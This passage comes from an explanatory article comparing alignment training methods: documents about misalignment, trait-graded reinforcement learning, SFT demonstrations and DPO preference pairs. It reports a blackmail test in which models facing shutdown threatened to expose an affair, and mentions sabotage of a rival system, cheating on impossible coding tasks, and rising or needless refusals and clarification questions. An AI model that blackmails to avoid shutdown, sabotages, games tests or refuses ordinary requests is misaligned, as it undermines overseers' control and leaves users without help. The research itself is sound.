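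OpenAI suggests that both sets may have helped by making misalignment more prominent as a subject. The sets overlap a good deal, because each describes an AI facing both options and gives its reasons. If OpenAI is right, a model may learn more from seeing the two options side by side than from the character's choice. That would support using contrast, but OpenAI offers the idea only as a hypothesis and has no explanation for the reversals.

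The different outcomes may depend on the training that follows. The documents' effect lasted in Anthropic's models, which then had reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, and in those of Tice and colleagues, whose SFT data included 150,000 safety examples. It mostly vanished in OpenAI's experiment, where no later training concerned safety. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) likewise found that the advantage from documents about values disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction tuning. Refusals taught by SFT also weakened when later training left out harmful prompts.

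### Rewarding good traits

Reinforcement learning can also teach principles by turning them into grading criteria. For *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers generated realistic conversations to test 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 fields. The criteria for each conversation describe what a good response should do and which failures it should avoid. In one example, a blogger asks about a study that the assistant cited earlier but nobody can find. The response should clearly retract the claim and not invent new citations.

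These conversations replaced 5% of the model's usual reinforcement learning data. The resulting model beat one trained on the usual data alone with the same compute in 44 of 53 tests outside the training set, by 9.1 percentage points on average. Thirty tests showed a statistically significant improvement, and three showed a significant decline. When the researchers used only health conversations, the model still improved in 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For instance, its score for not cheating on impossible coding problems rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

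Reinforcement learning of this kind usually grades several samples per prompt, and the lower-graded ones serve as rejected responses even though the training uses no preference pairs. The model generates these samples itself, so the grading applies the stated principles to the mistakes the model currently makes.

The improvement depended largely on the grades. In a control experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model rewarded for good traits improved on seven. As with Anthropic's advice data, challenging prompts had little effect until the training target reflected the principles.

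The model's refusal rate also rose, from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests, where refusing may often have been appropriate, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. The rise in everyday chats suggests that the range of acceptable behaviour became slightly narrower for ordinary requests. Refusals do not explain the better scores, because the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests in cases where neither model refused.

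### Adding rejected responses

None of these experiments compares good demonstrations with preference pairs. Anthropic's SFT experiments did not include rejected responses, so the improvement from 15% to 3% shows how much the content of a demonstration matters, but not whether pairs would have done better. Kutasov and colleagues used SFT mainly because it allows quick experiments. They report that the same prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards, which suggests that the training method mattered less than what it rewarded or demonstrated.

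Google DeepMind's interpretability team came closer to the missing comparison when it applied both Anthropic methods to Gemini 3 Flash. The team wrote a list of good traits and generated conversations in which they would matter. A stronger Gemini model answered with the relevant trait in its system prompt, then critiqued and refined its answer. SFT on these answers improved Gemini 3 Flash on all four kinds of safety test, which included agent tasks and long conversations with a persistent opponent. Training on documents about the traits before SFT helped on most of the tests.

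For contrast, the team added a rejected response to each prompt, generated without the trait in the system prompt. Ordinary DPO mostly made the rejected responses less likely without making the preferred ones more likely. A bounded form of DPO, designed to prevent this, sometimes did slightly better than SFT but was harder to keep stable, and the team concluded that it was not worth using. The team published no figures for this comparison. It had also already put a lot of work into the demonstrations, so the rejected responses may have had less to add.

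The same project showed a typical weakness of one-sided data. To teach the model when to ask for clarification, the team demonstrated clarifying questions in response to vague requests. Each example was reasonable, but the model began asking for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?". As with training only on refusals of harmful prompts, the examples were consistent with a rule of always responding the same way. Mixing in ordinary SFT data helped here too, and the team also searched its data for patterns that appeared too often. Even when the training data explains a trait, it still needs prompts where the model should show little or none of that trait.

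### Whether a stated reason works as contrast

Responses that include reasons often mention a rejected option. After training on the advice data, Claude Sonnet 4 listed five options in its reasoning during the blackmail test. It rejected the first, threatening to expose the affair, as manipulative, then decided to comply with the shutdown. Like a preference pair, this text contains both a bad action and a judgement against it.

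SFT, however, raises the probability of both parts, including the words that describe blackmail. It helps by changing what the model writes after those words. Suppose an agent sometimes writes about an unethical option before acting, and is more likely to take that option once it has done so. The figures below are invented.

| | Discusses the option | Takes it after discussing it | Takes it otherwise | Violation rate |
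|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Demonstrations that never mention the option | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Demonstrations that discuss and reject it | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Demonstrations that never mention the option make the agent less likely to bring it up, but they include no example of what to do once it has. Demonstrations in which the agent discusses and rejects the option supply that example. At that point the agent can continue in roughly two ways, taking the option or leaving it, so training it to leave the option makes taking it less likely, almost as directly as training on a rejected response would. SFT usually lowers the probability of good and bad alternatives together, as it did with carbon dioxide and salt water, but here there are few other good alternatives.

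Transcripts from the blackmail test fit this account. Models that chose blackmail often discussed the ethics first, called the matter a grey area, and went ahead because the stakes were high. Other evidence counts against the idea that naming the option matters most. One ordinary response published by Kutasov and colleagues also mentions a plan to sabotage a rival system and rejects it in a sentence, yet this kind of data reached only 15%. Their generated documents helped too, although the instructions for writing them prohibited quoting Claude behaving badly.

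None of these studies used demonstrations that keep the reasons but remove every mention of the rejected option, which would be needed to separate the two explanations. Naming the rejected option could also backfire, because models asked for something other than Madrid often still answer "Madrid".

Kutasov and colleagues found another way to make good demonstrations address a likely mistake. In one version of the test-like data, they put an instruction before each response telling the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. The responses were still highly aligned, and training on them reduced misalignment further. No response in that data was marked as bad, but the instruction made misconduct more likely, so training on each good response had more to correct.
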